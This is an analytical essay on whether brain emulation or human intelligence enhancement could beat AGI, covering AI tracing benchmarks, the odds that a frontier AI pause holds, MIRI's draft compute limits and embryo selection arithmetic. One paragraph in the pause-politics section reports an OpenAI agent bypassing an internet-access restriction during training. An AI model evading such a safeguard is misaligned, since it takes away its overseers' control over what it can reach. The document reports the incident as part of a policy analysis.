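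This schedule assumes the project goes well. At the fast expansion rate, imaging a human brain in four months would take 48,000 microscopes, and factories would have to build them while other teams were still working on the rules. The microscope would also need its sharper lens by then. Two to four months of testing on mice leaves little time to check whether an emulation learns normally over a long period. If the first mouse emulation failed because of unknown biology, the project could take several years even with AGI.

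### Why the strongest tools may come too late

Cutting a 25-year programme to 20 months would remove 93% of the time, and cutting it to seven months would remove about 98%. Better tracing and modelling alone couldn't save that much. AI would also have to speed up the engineering, the factories and the search for missing biology. An AI that could do all of this would be close to AGI, so it may arrive only when AGI does.

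Suppose AGI is ten years away. Tools that made 60% of the emulation work ten times as fast would leave 11.5 years even if they were available today, so emulation would still come second. If researchers had to wait five years for the tools, the total would be

5 + (20 × 0.46) = 14.2 years

Tools that sped up 95% of the work tenfold could allow brain emulation to arrive before AGI, but only if the tools were available at least two and a half years before AGI.

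Such broad tools would probably bring AGI closer as well. AI companies run most of their experiments on computers, so they can use a better research assistant immediately, while emulation researchers still have to wait for tissue and microscopes. Faster tools might reduce the gap in years, because emulation has more years of work left to shorten, but they would be unlikely to make emulation arrive first.

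### Improving narrow tools while holding back general AI

One reply is that emulation doesn't need general AI. Governments could restrict the most capable general systems and let researchers keep improving narrow ones, such as software that traces neurons. If this worked, AI tools could speed up emulation without speeding up AGI.

The evidence from tracing supports this. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading general models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on finding split and merge errors in images of mouse and fly brains. Given four examples, the two models scored 62% to 76%, where guessing would score 50%. Small networks trained only for this task scored 74% to 95%, and much smaller open models did about as well after some extra training on proofreaders' decisions.

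The test put the two leading models at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues didn't train them for the task and asked for one-word answers. General models may do better when they can examine a neuron from several angles and reason about it. In *ConnectomeBench*, which used three-dimensional shapes instead of raw microscope images, older general models scored 75% to 85% at correcting split errors, though the best still did worse than experts. Even so, tracing clearly doesn't require the most capable general AI.

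Some general training seems to help with unfamiliar tissue. Li and colleagues took models trained on data from mice and flies and tested them on human tissue. The best open model, Gemma 4 12B, scored 77% on merge errors, and the best small network scored 67%. The difference is uncertain because the benchmark's full test set has only 60 such cases from human tissue. Gemma 4 12B can run on far less computing power than a frontier system, so a limit on frontier AI could still allow models of its size.

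Narrow tools seem less adequate for the rest of the programme. They could probably steer a microscope, and they might learn to predict how a neuron behaves from its structure and molecules. But working out why a mouse emulation failed takes knowledge of biology, chemistry, optics and software, and the ability to plan new experiments. An AI that was good at this would be hard to describe as narrow, and it could probably do other kinds of research too.

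Another problem is that even a narrow tool for studying the brain could help people build general AI. Jain and Lichtman expect connectomes to inspire AI systems that are more powerful and need less data. The risk is small for tracing software and larger for a model that reveals how the brain learns.

If narrow AI tools could handle tracing, much of the modelling and the steering of microscopes, they might speed up work that takes around 40% of the programme's time, though nobody has measured the share. Doing that work ten times as fast would cut a 25-year programme to 16 years, most of them spent on experiments and engineering that still depended on people.

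## How long a pause on frontier AI would have to last

With a hundredfold increase in funding, a useful emulation might arrive in about 25 years, or in 16 if narrow AI tools worked well. Engineered AGI could easily arrive sooner. Some people therefore want governments to halt frontier AI until emulated humans can do the work that AGI would have done, or oversee its development. A pause that long would have to survive several changes of government in most of the countries that joined it.

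### Who wants to pause until emulation arrives

Much of the support comes from people at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI's governance team, drafts an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI training and bans the most dangerous AI research. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, whether or not anyone had emulated a brain by then.

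Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who made MIRI's case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a treaty of unlimited duration, according to Bostrom. He says they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, with a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses" to guide the transition.

Support for waiting until emulation works is more informal. At least one supporter of a rival plan, in which governments would let AI advance slowly under supervision, says a good world would pause until it had uploads or enhanced humans. Another participant in these debates ranks a moratorium first, uploads second and superintelligence made by machine learning last, and would fund uploading research while campaigning for the moratorium. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* is sceptical about emulation in general but says the case for funding it is strongest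 in a world with a global moratorium. Without one, emulations would probably arrive after AGI and cost far more to run.

Byrnes adds that emulations could make a ban on AGI easier to keep by doing the work that AGI would otherwise do. Governments and companies want AGI largely for that work, so they would give up less by banning it. Another supporter of uploading expects emulated scientists to improve computer security and perhaps earn enough to buy up the chips that a reckless AI developer would need.

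At present prices, emulations could fill only a tiny part of that place. Even all the world's AI chips could run only about 2,000 emulations at once, which would do as much work as about 44,000 full-time employees, the workforce of one large company. If developers could compress an emulation to run on 15 H100s, the same chips could do the work of about 12 million people. Byrnes's argument therefore holds only if emulations become much cheaper than the first ones are likely to be.

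### Decades needed, a year or two requested

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for "an extra year or two". Without AGI's help, emulation would take about 25 years if its budget increased a hundredfold, and about 40 if funding grew only modestly. The pause would also have to continue after the first emulation arrived, because emulated researchers would need time to do anything useful.

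Scher and colleagues write that a halt could last "potentially decades", because nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe. They think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it might not be enough.

A pause of a year or two could be long enough if it began when AI was already close to AGI. The AI could then do most of the emulation research, which on the memo's estimate would take seven to 20 months. Engineered AGI would have come first in the ordinary sense, but emulated humans might still arrive before superintelligence. Governments would have to let a very capable AI run the research, prevent anyone from improving that AI, and trust its work on the emulations meant to oversee it. MIRI's draft rules this out, since Scher and colleagues want to stop progress before any AI can automate AI research.

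The length of a pause also depends on who joins. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce a halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A 25-year pause would therefore need nearly worldwide enforcement. MIRI argues that not every country has to sign, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter most attempts to build superintelligence elsewhere. That is plausible while frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, but would become less so if a few were enough.

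### Pause politics in October 2026

Pauses so far have been voluntary and short. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI describes pausing some of its training for two weeks in August and delaying its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September, one of its agents bypassed a restriction on internet access during training. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that the company then paused all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. OpenAI will itself decide when to resume, and says it will do so when it is confident in its new safeguards.

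Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). Competition still limits what the companies will promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now continue development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

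The US government opposes a halt. On 29 September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). The same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

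The dialogue resembles an early step on the path that MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lays out. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, then open secure channels between officials, and only later negotiate limits on training that each side can verify. A channel and a dialogue are still far from such limits. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. Support for a short slowdown has grown since then, but there is little sign of support for a ban lasting decades.

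### The chance that a pause lasts

The simplest model of a pause gives it the same chance of collapsing every year. If that chance is h, the probability that the pause lasts T years is

P(T) = e<sup>−hT</sup>

where e is about 2.718. At 5% a year, a pause has a 90% chance of lasting two years but only a 29% chance of lasting 25.

| Chance of collapse per year | 2 years | 16 years | 25 years | 40 years |
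|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 85% | 78% | 67% |
| 2% | 96% | 73% | 61% | 45% |
| 5% | 90% | 45% | 29% | 14% |
| 10% | 82% | 20% | 8% | 2% |

For a pause to have an even chance of lasting 25 years, its risk of collapse has to stay below about 2.8% a year. If emulated researchers then needed another five years to finish their work, the limit would be about 2.3%.

Nobody knows how long a pause would hold. MIRI models its draft agreement partly on arms-control treaties, whose records vary. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ended in 1936, and the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, even though North Korea left it and tested nuclear weapons, but an AI pause might fail completely if one country built superintelligence. People who have acted out agreements like MIRI's in war games report that the agreements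 often break down.

The rate probably wouldn't stay constant either. It might fall as inspectors gained experience and governments got used to the rules, or rise as better algorithms made cheating easier. If it started at 2% and rose by a quarter of a percentage point each year, the pause would have a 28% chance of lasting 25 years, almost the same as with a steady 5%.

Uncertainty about the annual rate at which a pause might end somewhat improves its odds of lasting. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, the chance of lasting 25 years is the average of 78% and 8%, or 43%, whereas a known rate of 5.5% would give only 25%. Most of that 43% comes from the possibility that the pause is very stable.

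The draft agreement requires a country to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, and the other members can use that time to stop it from keeping the means to build superintelligence. That year might also be enough to finish an emulation if researchers had already started and had AGI-level help, but it would make little difference to a project still ten years from completion.

### What finishing sooner adds

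Work done before a pause could help by making emulation arrive before the pause collapses. The memo estimates the benefit with the same model, measured in months. Suppose an emulation would take T months and earlier spending makes it arrive D months sooner. The spending changes the outcome only if the pause collapses during those D months, which has a probability of

e<sup>−h(T−D)</sup> − e<sup>−hT</sup> ≈ hD e<sup>−hT</sup>

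when D is small. If h is very low, the pause will probably last long enough anyway. If h is very high, the pause will probably collapse before even the faster project finishes. To find the value of h that makes the benefit largest, set the derivative to zero:

D e<sup>−hT</sup>(1 − hT) = 0

This gives h = 1/T, so finishing sooner helps most when the average life of the pause equals the time needed to build the emulation. Putting that value back into the approximation gives a maximum benefit of

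D/(eT)

The memo assumes that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months of a 12-month project. This would raise the chance of finishing before the pause ends by at most 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 percentage points. The memo lowers this to 0.3 points because the pause is unlikely to have exactly the degree of instability at which saving time helps most. Even 0.3 may be too high for a fairly stable pause. If the pause had a 5% chance of ending each year, the benefit would be only about 0.1 points, since the pause would almost certainly last the full 12 months anyway.

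The result is this small because the memo assumes AGI does most of the work of developing emulation. In a pause that began before AGI, spending could save years. If the risk of the pause ending is 5% a year, a hundredfold budget that cut the wait from 40 years to 25 would raise the chance of finishing in time from 14% to 29%. Narrow AI tools that cut the wait to 16 years would raise it to 45%. People who expect an early pause therefore have much more reason to fund emulation than the memo's calculation suggests, though it would take far more than $100 million.

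### What a dollar buys on the memo's figures

To estimate the value of a $100 million donation, the memo multiplies four numbers:

1. a 10% chance that copies of trusted people would provide a safety benefit that nothing cheaper could provide
2. a 10% chance, if so, that world politics would permit a moratorium
3. a 0.3% chance that the donation makes emulation arrive before the moratorium collapses
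4. a 10-percentage-point reduction in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) if it does

The product is

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.003 × 0.10 = 0.000003

so $100 million would reduce existential risk by about three in a million. At the same rate, $1 billion would reduce it by 0.003 percentage points. The memo actually expects larger donations to do worse per dollar, and credits $10 million with saving half as much time as $100 million. Its writer thinks a $10 million donation might be worth making but that $1 billion looks considerably below the bar.

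The first two numbers give a 1% chance that the moratorium holds for a while and emulations help. This is the weakest part of the estimate, since the memo offers no data for either number. Someone who expects engineered AI to be very hard to make safe might put the chance that emulations help at 50% instead of 10%. There is also a good argument for a lower figure, because a moratorium would give ordinary human researchers more time too, and they cost a fraction of what emulations do. Emulations would be worth the expense only if they could do something that biological people could not do in the same extra years.

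The chance of a moratorium is just as hard to estimate. It could be well above 10% if the dangers became obvious, and the summer's incidents show how quickly companies can change course after a scare. But the memo's argument requires a moratorium that most of the world obeys, so a company pausing its own training would not be enough.

The other inputs are also judgements. Someone who thinks building superintelligence would probably cause extinction would put the reduction in risk well above 10 percentage points. The estimate of time saved may be too low, since preventing a single failed mouse test could save more. The table shows how much the result changes across a reasonable range of inputs. It assumes that the benefit from finishing sooner is proportional to the time saved.

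| Input, for $100 million | Sceptical | Memo | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that emulations would be useful | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of a moratorium, if so | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Time saved | 0.1 months | 0.3 months | 1 month |
| Reduction in risk if emulation arrives in time | 5 points | 10 points | 50 points |
| Overall reduction in risk | 0.05 in a million | 3 in a million | 500 in a million |

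The sceptical and favourable results differ by a factor of 10,000, so we can't use the estimate to decide whether emulation deserves funding, but it helps show what a supporter has to believe.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the same $100 million would speed up AGI. The memo separately estimates that it would bring AGI forward by about 0.8 days, and treats this as negligible. But if a year's delay before AGI reduced existential risk by one percentage point, losing 0.8 days would increase it by about 22 in a million, which is seven times the benefit. The harm and benefit would be equal if a year's delay reduced the risk by only about 0.14 percentage points, and most people who want a long pause presumably think it would reduce the risk by more than that. On the memo's central figures, they should therefore oppose general funding for emulation. They could still support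 work on microscopes and tracing, which probably does much less to speed up AI.

### Better algorithms could outgrow the limits

MIRI's draft controls AI mainly by limiting the number of operations developers can use to train a model. Inspectors must approve and monitor training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the agreement prohibits larger ones. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, four times the maximum.

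A fixed limit gets weaker as algorithms improve, because developers can train a better model with the same number of operations. The largest training runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 500 times the limit. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, developers could match those models within the limit after nine years. If the halving took two years, they could do it after 18. To prevent this for 25 years, the halving would have to take at least 2.8 years. The 2025 models were not AGI, and the agreement would let people keep using existing AI, so matching them wouldn't be a disaster in itself, but algorithms would keep improving after that.

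Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on algorithms, and the agreement's technical body could lower the limits. They think inspectors could enforce the research ban partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

Byrnes doubts that anyone can stop basic AI research worldwide. He points out that scientists everywhere can still legally do research that could make uranium enrichment cheap, and that nobody has the job of checking. But Benson-Tilsen thinks a treaty combined with professional norms and social stigma could delay AGI significantly, though not forever, by making researchers reluctant to pursue or share certain ideas.

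Emulation research makes this problem worse. Benson-Tilsen argues that it amounts to AGI research, and a rough calculation supports his concern. If 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second are enough to match the brain's useful work, as Carlsmith estimated, a system that learned as efficiently as a person would use about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 20 years of experience, which is below the draft's maximum for training. About 15 H100s could run such a system, and the draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.

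The training would still need approval, because it would take more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations, but a small hidden cluster would be hard to find. Nobody knows how to build such a system now, but a project that worked out how the brain learns might reveal a way. Limits on chips would then offer little protection. A coalition that funded emulation during a pause would have to keep the update rules secret, possibly for decades, while many laboratories worked on them.

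### Where an emulation could legally run

An emulation would use far more computing than the draft allows people to use freely. At a central estimate of 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, it would pass every threshold for AI training within three weeks.

| Rule in MIRI's draft | Threshold | One emulation at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips allowed outside monitored facilities | 16 H100-equivalents | About 20,000 |
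| Training that requires monitoring | 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Passes it in about five hours |
| Ban on further training of an existing model | 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Passes it in about two days |
| Ban on any training | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Passes it in about 19 days |

Only the rule on chips clearly applies to brain emulation. The other thresholds are for AI training, and running an emulation might instead count as using a finished model. But a useful emulation learns, so its synapses keep changing as it runs, much as an AI's parameters change in training. MIRI doesn't discuss brain emulation in its summary, so a coalition that wanted emulation to end the pause would need to write an explicit exception.

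The draft leaves some room for an emulation project. It permits narrow applications such as scientific discovery, and the technical body can authorise specialised training runs for safety or medical purposes. But the governing council would start with only the United States and China as members and would have to act unanimously. Either country could therefore block an emulation project, and might well do so if the other planned to run copies of its own officials or scientists.

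Monitoring would be difficult too. The owner of a large cluster must show that its chips aren't doing prohibited training, and the facility has to close if inspectors can't verify this. Inspectors may also limit how fast data can move between chips. That would hinder AI training, but a strict limit could also slow or stop an emulation spread over 20,000 chips, because it has to pass spikes between them quickly.

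One way around this would be to use different chips. An emulation gains nothing from the circuits that multiply large, dense tables of numbers, which perform most of the computation in AI training. Chips with plenty of memory but without those circuits could run an emulation and would be poor at training AI. Inspectors could check the chip design once instead of monitoring every program. But someone would have to develop such chips, and the draft restricts research on more efficient AI chips and on how to manufacture them.

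Those restrictions could also keep emulations expensive, because cheaper hardware was the main hope of bringing the cost of an hour of emulated thought down to a human's hourly wage. If the pause froze chip technology for 25 years, emulations might still be too expensive for most work when they arrived. Byrnes's hope that they would fill AGI's economic role, and so help keep the ban in force, would then depend almost entirely on compression.

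A pause could also end if researchers found a convincing way to make superintelligence safe, or if governments moved to supervised development, in which AI advances only as far as people can control it and does much of the safety research itself. Or the pause could last until biologically enhanced researchers were ready to take over the safety research, an option that wouldn't require any of the restricted chips.

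## Emulation compared with biological intelligence enhancement

Biological enhancement is the main alternative to emulation among plans that would use a pause to make humans more capable. Scientists would raise people's intelligence by choosing or editing embryos, or by changing adults' brains. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour genetic methods, and Benson-Tilsen largely shares their hope for them. He cofounded the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that promotes human genetic engineering.

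In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen sets a target of many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above the mean. IQ tests have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so this would be an IQ of about 205, if any test could measure it. By chance, one person in a trillion would be that able, and far fewer than a trillion people have ever lived. Benson-Tilsen thinks safe AGI depends on solving philosophical problems that nobody alive can solve in the few decades available.

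More intelligent people might also build AGI sooner. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to lower the risk from AGI, but he invites counterarguments and acknowledges that he might persuade himself to abandon the work.

### Choosing the best of ten embryos

Embryo selection is the only one of these methods that parents can already use. A clinic fertilises several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. Software then calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait. The clinic implants the embryo with the highest score. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) reports that companies already screen embryos for IQ.

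The expected gain in IQ points is

gain = i(n) × R × 15/√2

where n is the number of embryos and i(n) is the expected value of the best of n random draws from a standard bell curve. R is the correlation between the score and IQ, so R² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains. The 15 converts the result into IQ points. Siblings have only half the genetic variance of the general population, so their scores are less spread out by a factor of √2.

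For ten embryos, i(n) is about 1.54. If the score explains 10% of the variance, R is 0.316, and the gain is

1.54 × 0.316 × 10.6 ≈ 5 points

| Share of variance explained | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos | 1,000 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 10% | 4 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 14% | 5 | 6 | 10 | 13 |
| 33% | 7 | 9 | 15 | 20 |

Selecting from 1,000 embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain, because each further improvement requires an even rarer embryo. The gain is proportional to the score's correlation with the trait (R), so a score that explains four times as much variance (R²) only doubles the gain.

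Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated a larger gain of 11.5 points from selecting the best of ten embryos. They assumed that the IQs of embryos from the same parents have a standard deviation of 7.5 points and that clinics could rank the embryos correctly. In the formula above, this would require a score that explained half of all the variance in IQ, several times what scores explain today.

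### Why real gains are smaller

The formula assumes that all ten embryos are healthy, that the chosen one becomes a baby, that a score measured on unrelated people works equally well on siblings, and that the parents' genes for intelligence are unrelated. Couples often resemble each other, and if they chose each other partly for intelligence, their embryos will differ less than the formula assumes.

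That last assumption is often wrong. A gene variant can correlate with IQ in the general population because parents who carry it also give their children a more stimulating home. All the embryos of one couple would grow up in the same home, so this part of the score doesn't help in choosing between them. This loss of predictive power is separate from the √2, which accounts only for siblings being genetically more alike.

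King's College London's *Charting child development using adult polygenic scores* reports that public scores explain about 12% of the variance in cognitive ability by early adulthood. That would give a gain of 5.6 IQ points if the scores worked equally well within families. But *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* reports that a leading published score explains only 4.9% within families, which gives 3.6 points. It estimates that the best possible score of this kind would explain 14%, which gives about 6 points. By comparison, a person's scores on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by an average of 8 points.

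A newer commercial score may already be close to that limit. Its correlation with a short reasoning test is 0.41 among unrelated people and 0.36 between siblings, which implies a gain of 5.8 points from selecting among ten embryos. The developers argue that a test lasting a few minutes measures intelligence poorly, and that correcting for this would raise the gain to about 7 points. The correction is reasonable, but they haven't published their full method, so outsiders can't verify the score. Its effect is also about a third smaller in African Americans and 40% smaller in East Asian Americans than in people of European descent.

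Fertility treatment wastes much of the remaining gain. Patients typically have about five embryos to choose from, and the best one may not survive freezing or implant successfully. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses using records from two groups of patients. With the best score available in 2016, selecting from ten embryos would have gained about 3 points in theory, but the realistic gains were 0.4 and 0.7 points for the two groups. Better scores have since raised the theoretical gain, but patients still lose embryos.

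*A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing cycles*, which examined scores for breast cancer risk, advises against routinely choosing embryos by polygenic scores alone. Researchers haven't fully tested the scores on embryos and don't know the long-term effects on children's health.

Even a full 5-point IQ gain would add few exceptional researchers. If every baby gained 5 points, about 2.8 times as many people would have an IQ above 145, but Gwern doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use the necessary fertility treatment. At that rate, the number would rise by only 18%. A baby conceived in late 2026 would turn 20 in 2047 and might need several more years of study before doing useful research.

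### Several generations in a laboratory

Large gains from selection would require many more eggs than doctors can safely collect. Scientists hope to make more by turning skin or blood cells into stem cells, and then into eggs and sperm. Parents could then choose among hundreds of embryos, but the table shows that this alone would add only a few points with current scores.

Iterated embryo selection would use the same technology to fit several generations into a much shorter time. Shulman first described it in its current form in 2009, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. Scientists would:

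1. grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of many donors
2. combine them to make embryos
3. read the embryos' DNA and keep those with the highest scores
4. turn cells from the chosen embryos into new eggs and sperm, and repeat

Nobody would implant an embryo until the last round. If each round added 5 points, ten rounds would add 50, but the true gain would probably be smaller because selection gradually uses up the useful genetic differences among the donors. The score would also become less reliable as the embryos grew less like the people researchers had tested it on. Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have a significant but probably not drastic effect over 50 years, and thought lab-grown eggs and sperm could make very large changes possible.

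Benson-Tilsen prefers a related method that would repeatedly select cells during meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm, without making an embryo each time. He calculates that raising the polygenic score by ten standard deviations would raise IQ by a third as much:

10 × 1/3 × 15 = 50 points

He thinks each genome might cost very roughly $100,000 and take a few months, if someone first finds a way to trigger meiosis in cells that can keep growing in a dish. Fifty points would be extraordinary, but it is less than half of the 105 points between an average person and his target. Reaching that target would require either exceptional parents or much more selection. Nobody knows whether the relationship between genetic scores and intelligence holds that far beyond the normal range.

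He thinks that choosing a genome is a largely solved problem and that the main bottleneck is getting a cell with that genome to develop into a healthy baby. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks on their DNA that control which genes are active in the embryo. A lab-grown cell may have the wrong marks, and scientists don't fully understand which ones are right or how to restore them.

An older Metaculus forecast gave 2033 as the median date for the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells. That would be one ordinary baby, and several rounds of selection would be harder. If the first strongly enhanced children were born between 2035 and 2040, they would turn 20 between 2055 and 2060. Gwern roughly estimated that the first embryos made by iterated selection would cost $1 million to $100 million, so the embryos might come from shared donors instead of each set of parents.

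### Editing an embryo's genes

Editing could add useful variants that neither parent has, so it doesn't depend on how many embryos the parents produce. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies with edited genomes. He later spent three years in prison. Newer tools change DNA more precisely, but most scientists still think it is too early to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

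A few companies want to change that. Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora, több cég is a génszerkesztett embriók témáját feszegeti* (2026) reports that Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised about $30 million from investors including OpenAI's Sam Altman. The companies say editing might eventually cost as little as $5,000. Another startup, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. One of the founders, Cathy Tie, has since started Origin Genomics.

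Origin's work is at an early stage. The company's scientists take stem cells from embryos donated by couples with serious inherited diseases and test which editing tools can correct the faulty gene. Tie says she is interested only in healthy children. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that companies in this field are honest about their motives and thinks their real business is improving babies.

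Even if editing could safely correct a single disease gene, raising intelligence would be much harder. A single mutation can cause a disease such as cystic fibrosis, so one successful edit might prevent it. But thousands of variants affect intelligence, each only slightly. Polygenic scores often rely on variants that are just inherited along with the ones that affect intelligence, so editing them could do nothing. Gwern also notes that current methods can't safely make more than a few different edits in one embryo, and that each edit risks damaging other DNA.

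The law is another obstacle. In the United States, it is illegal to use an edited embryo to have a baby, and Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering such experiments. Tie hopes to produce enough safety data to change this. Companies might go abroad instead, and the bioethicist R. Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism". Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute worries that a company will rush, make a mistake and set back the field. For intelligence, the limit on how many edits can be made safely seems likely to delay progress longer than the law, so embryo editing would probably not produce strongly enhanced adults any earlier than iterated selection would.

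### Adults who could start sooner

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Adults could also consent for themselves, and a project could choose experienced researchers.

Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates that editing genes in an adult brain could raise IQ by at most two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points. Getting the editing molecules into enough brain cells is difficult, and the edits can damage DNA. By adulthood, many of the relevant genes have already had their effect, and the periods when the brain learns most easily have passed. Even a 15-point gain in an experienced scientist would be valuable, but nobody has shown that the method can raise IQ.

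If a simple change to the brain made people more intelligent without drawbacks, evolution would probably have produced it already. Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law, after the mouse in a story about an experiment that temporarily raises intelligence. The law allows exceptions, because evolution is slow and a change that used to be too harmful may be worthwhile now. For example, a brain that used more energy would have been a serious disadvantage when food was scarce. A drug that restored childlike learning might be another exception, but Benson-Tilsen hasn't studied this idea enough to know whether it makes sense.

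Surgeons might also add brain tissue. Benson-Tilsen suggests growing more than 100 million neurons in a laboratory and transplanting them, though this would add only about 0.1% to the number of neurons in a human brain. A commenter who spent several years researching enhancement replied that connecting new neurons correctly in an adult brain is very hard. New connections that form after a brain injury sometimes make the patient worse, so adding many more neurons could do harm.

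Brain-computer interfaces face similar problems. Electrodes can already record from neurons and stimulate them, but according to Benson-Tilsen's survey from about 2024, implants provided fewer than 10,000 connections. He thought a major effect on problem-solving would probably require more than a million. If the number of connections doubled every three years, a hundredfold increase would take about 20 years. Electrodes also tend to kill the neurons around them.

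More connections wouldn't be enough, because programmers don't know what signals a computer should send to help someone think. Benson-Tilsen therefore prefers connecting distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people, and hopes the neurons would learn to use the link. Connecting two people might need only a hundredth as many connections, which is close to what implants can already provide, but he isn't sure it would make them much better at philosophy. The same commenter was more hopeful about brain-computer interfaces than Benson-Tilsen was.

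Nobody can reliably predict when adult intelligence enhancement will work. If a treatment worked in 2040, someone already working on AI safety might benefit within months. Benson-Tilsen estimates that an enhanced person who had to learn a new field might need about ten years, or until about 2050. If adult enhancement works at all, it is the route most likely to fit within a short pause, but the evidence that it can work is weaker than for any other route.

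### Which plan could finish first

Without help from AGI, neither plan is clearly faster. If lab-grown eggs and sperm worked in the 2030s, strongly enhanced people might reach adulthood in the late 2050s, later than emulation would arrive with very generous funding but sooner than it would without. Both plans therefore need slow AI progress or a pause lasting decades. The commenter on Benson-Tilsen's survey moved from enhancement to AI alignment because he didn't think there was time for even one generation.

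Very capable AI might finish an emulation within two years. It could also help develop lab-grown eggs or adult treatments, but enhanced children would still take much longer than two years to grow up. A pause would therefore favour emulation if it began just before AGI and still let researchers use the strongest existing systems. If it began early and held AI well below that level, embryo methods would be much more competitive.

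| | Emulation | Embryo methods | Adult methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| When useful work could start without AGI | About 2050 with far more money, otherwise 2060s or 2070s | 2047 for a gain of a few points, late 2050s for large gains | Unknown |
| Development cost | Tens to hundreds of billions of dollars | Probably millions to hundreds of millions | Unknown |
| Results along the way | Brain maps, better microscopes, models of small animals | Fewer inherited diseases, small IQ gains | Treatments for brain injury and paralysis |
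| Main legal barrier | A pause might ban the computers it needs | Bans on edited babies | Approval to treat healthy people |
| Likely kind of failure | A damaged mind, or discoveries that speed up AGI | Harm to children, or gains too small to matter | Brain damage, or no benefit |
| What limits its growth | The supply and price of chips | Births, and 20 years for each generation | Surgery or drug delivery for each person |

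The embryo methods look much cheaper than emulation, even if their development costs ten times the figure in the table. Researchers can use ordinary stem cell laboratories, and parents would pay for much of the later work. Even after emulation succeeds, the chips for a single emulation would, at today's prices, cost about as much each year as employing 875 senior professionals.

The two plans would also produce different kinds of help. An early emulation would be no more able than an ordinary human brain, or than the person whose brain was scanned, although it could be copied and might think up to five times as fast. Strong enhancement would produce people who could solve problems that nobody can solve now. Emulation has an advantage once computing becomes cheap if AI safety mainly needs more hours of skilled work, but a thousand copies of a good researcher might not be enough if it needs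 ideas that nobody alive could come up with.

Scientists could later improve an emulation by experimenting on copies, and it could grow without having to fit inside a skull. Benson-Tilsen considers that a danger as well as an advantage. The deeper parts of the brain strongly influence a person's values and are harder to model than the cortex, so an emulation could be intelligent but have distorted values. Enhancement starts with a working brain and changes it, so it is less likely to produce a strange mind.

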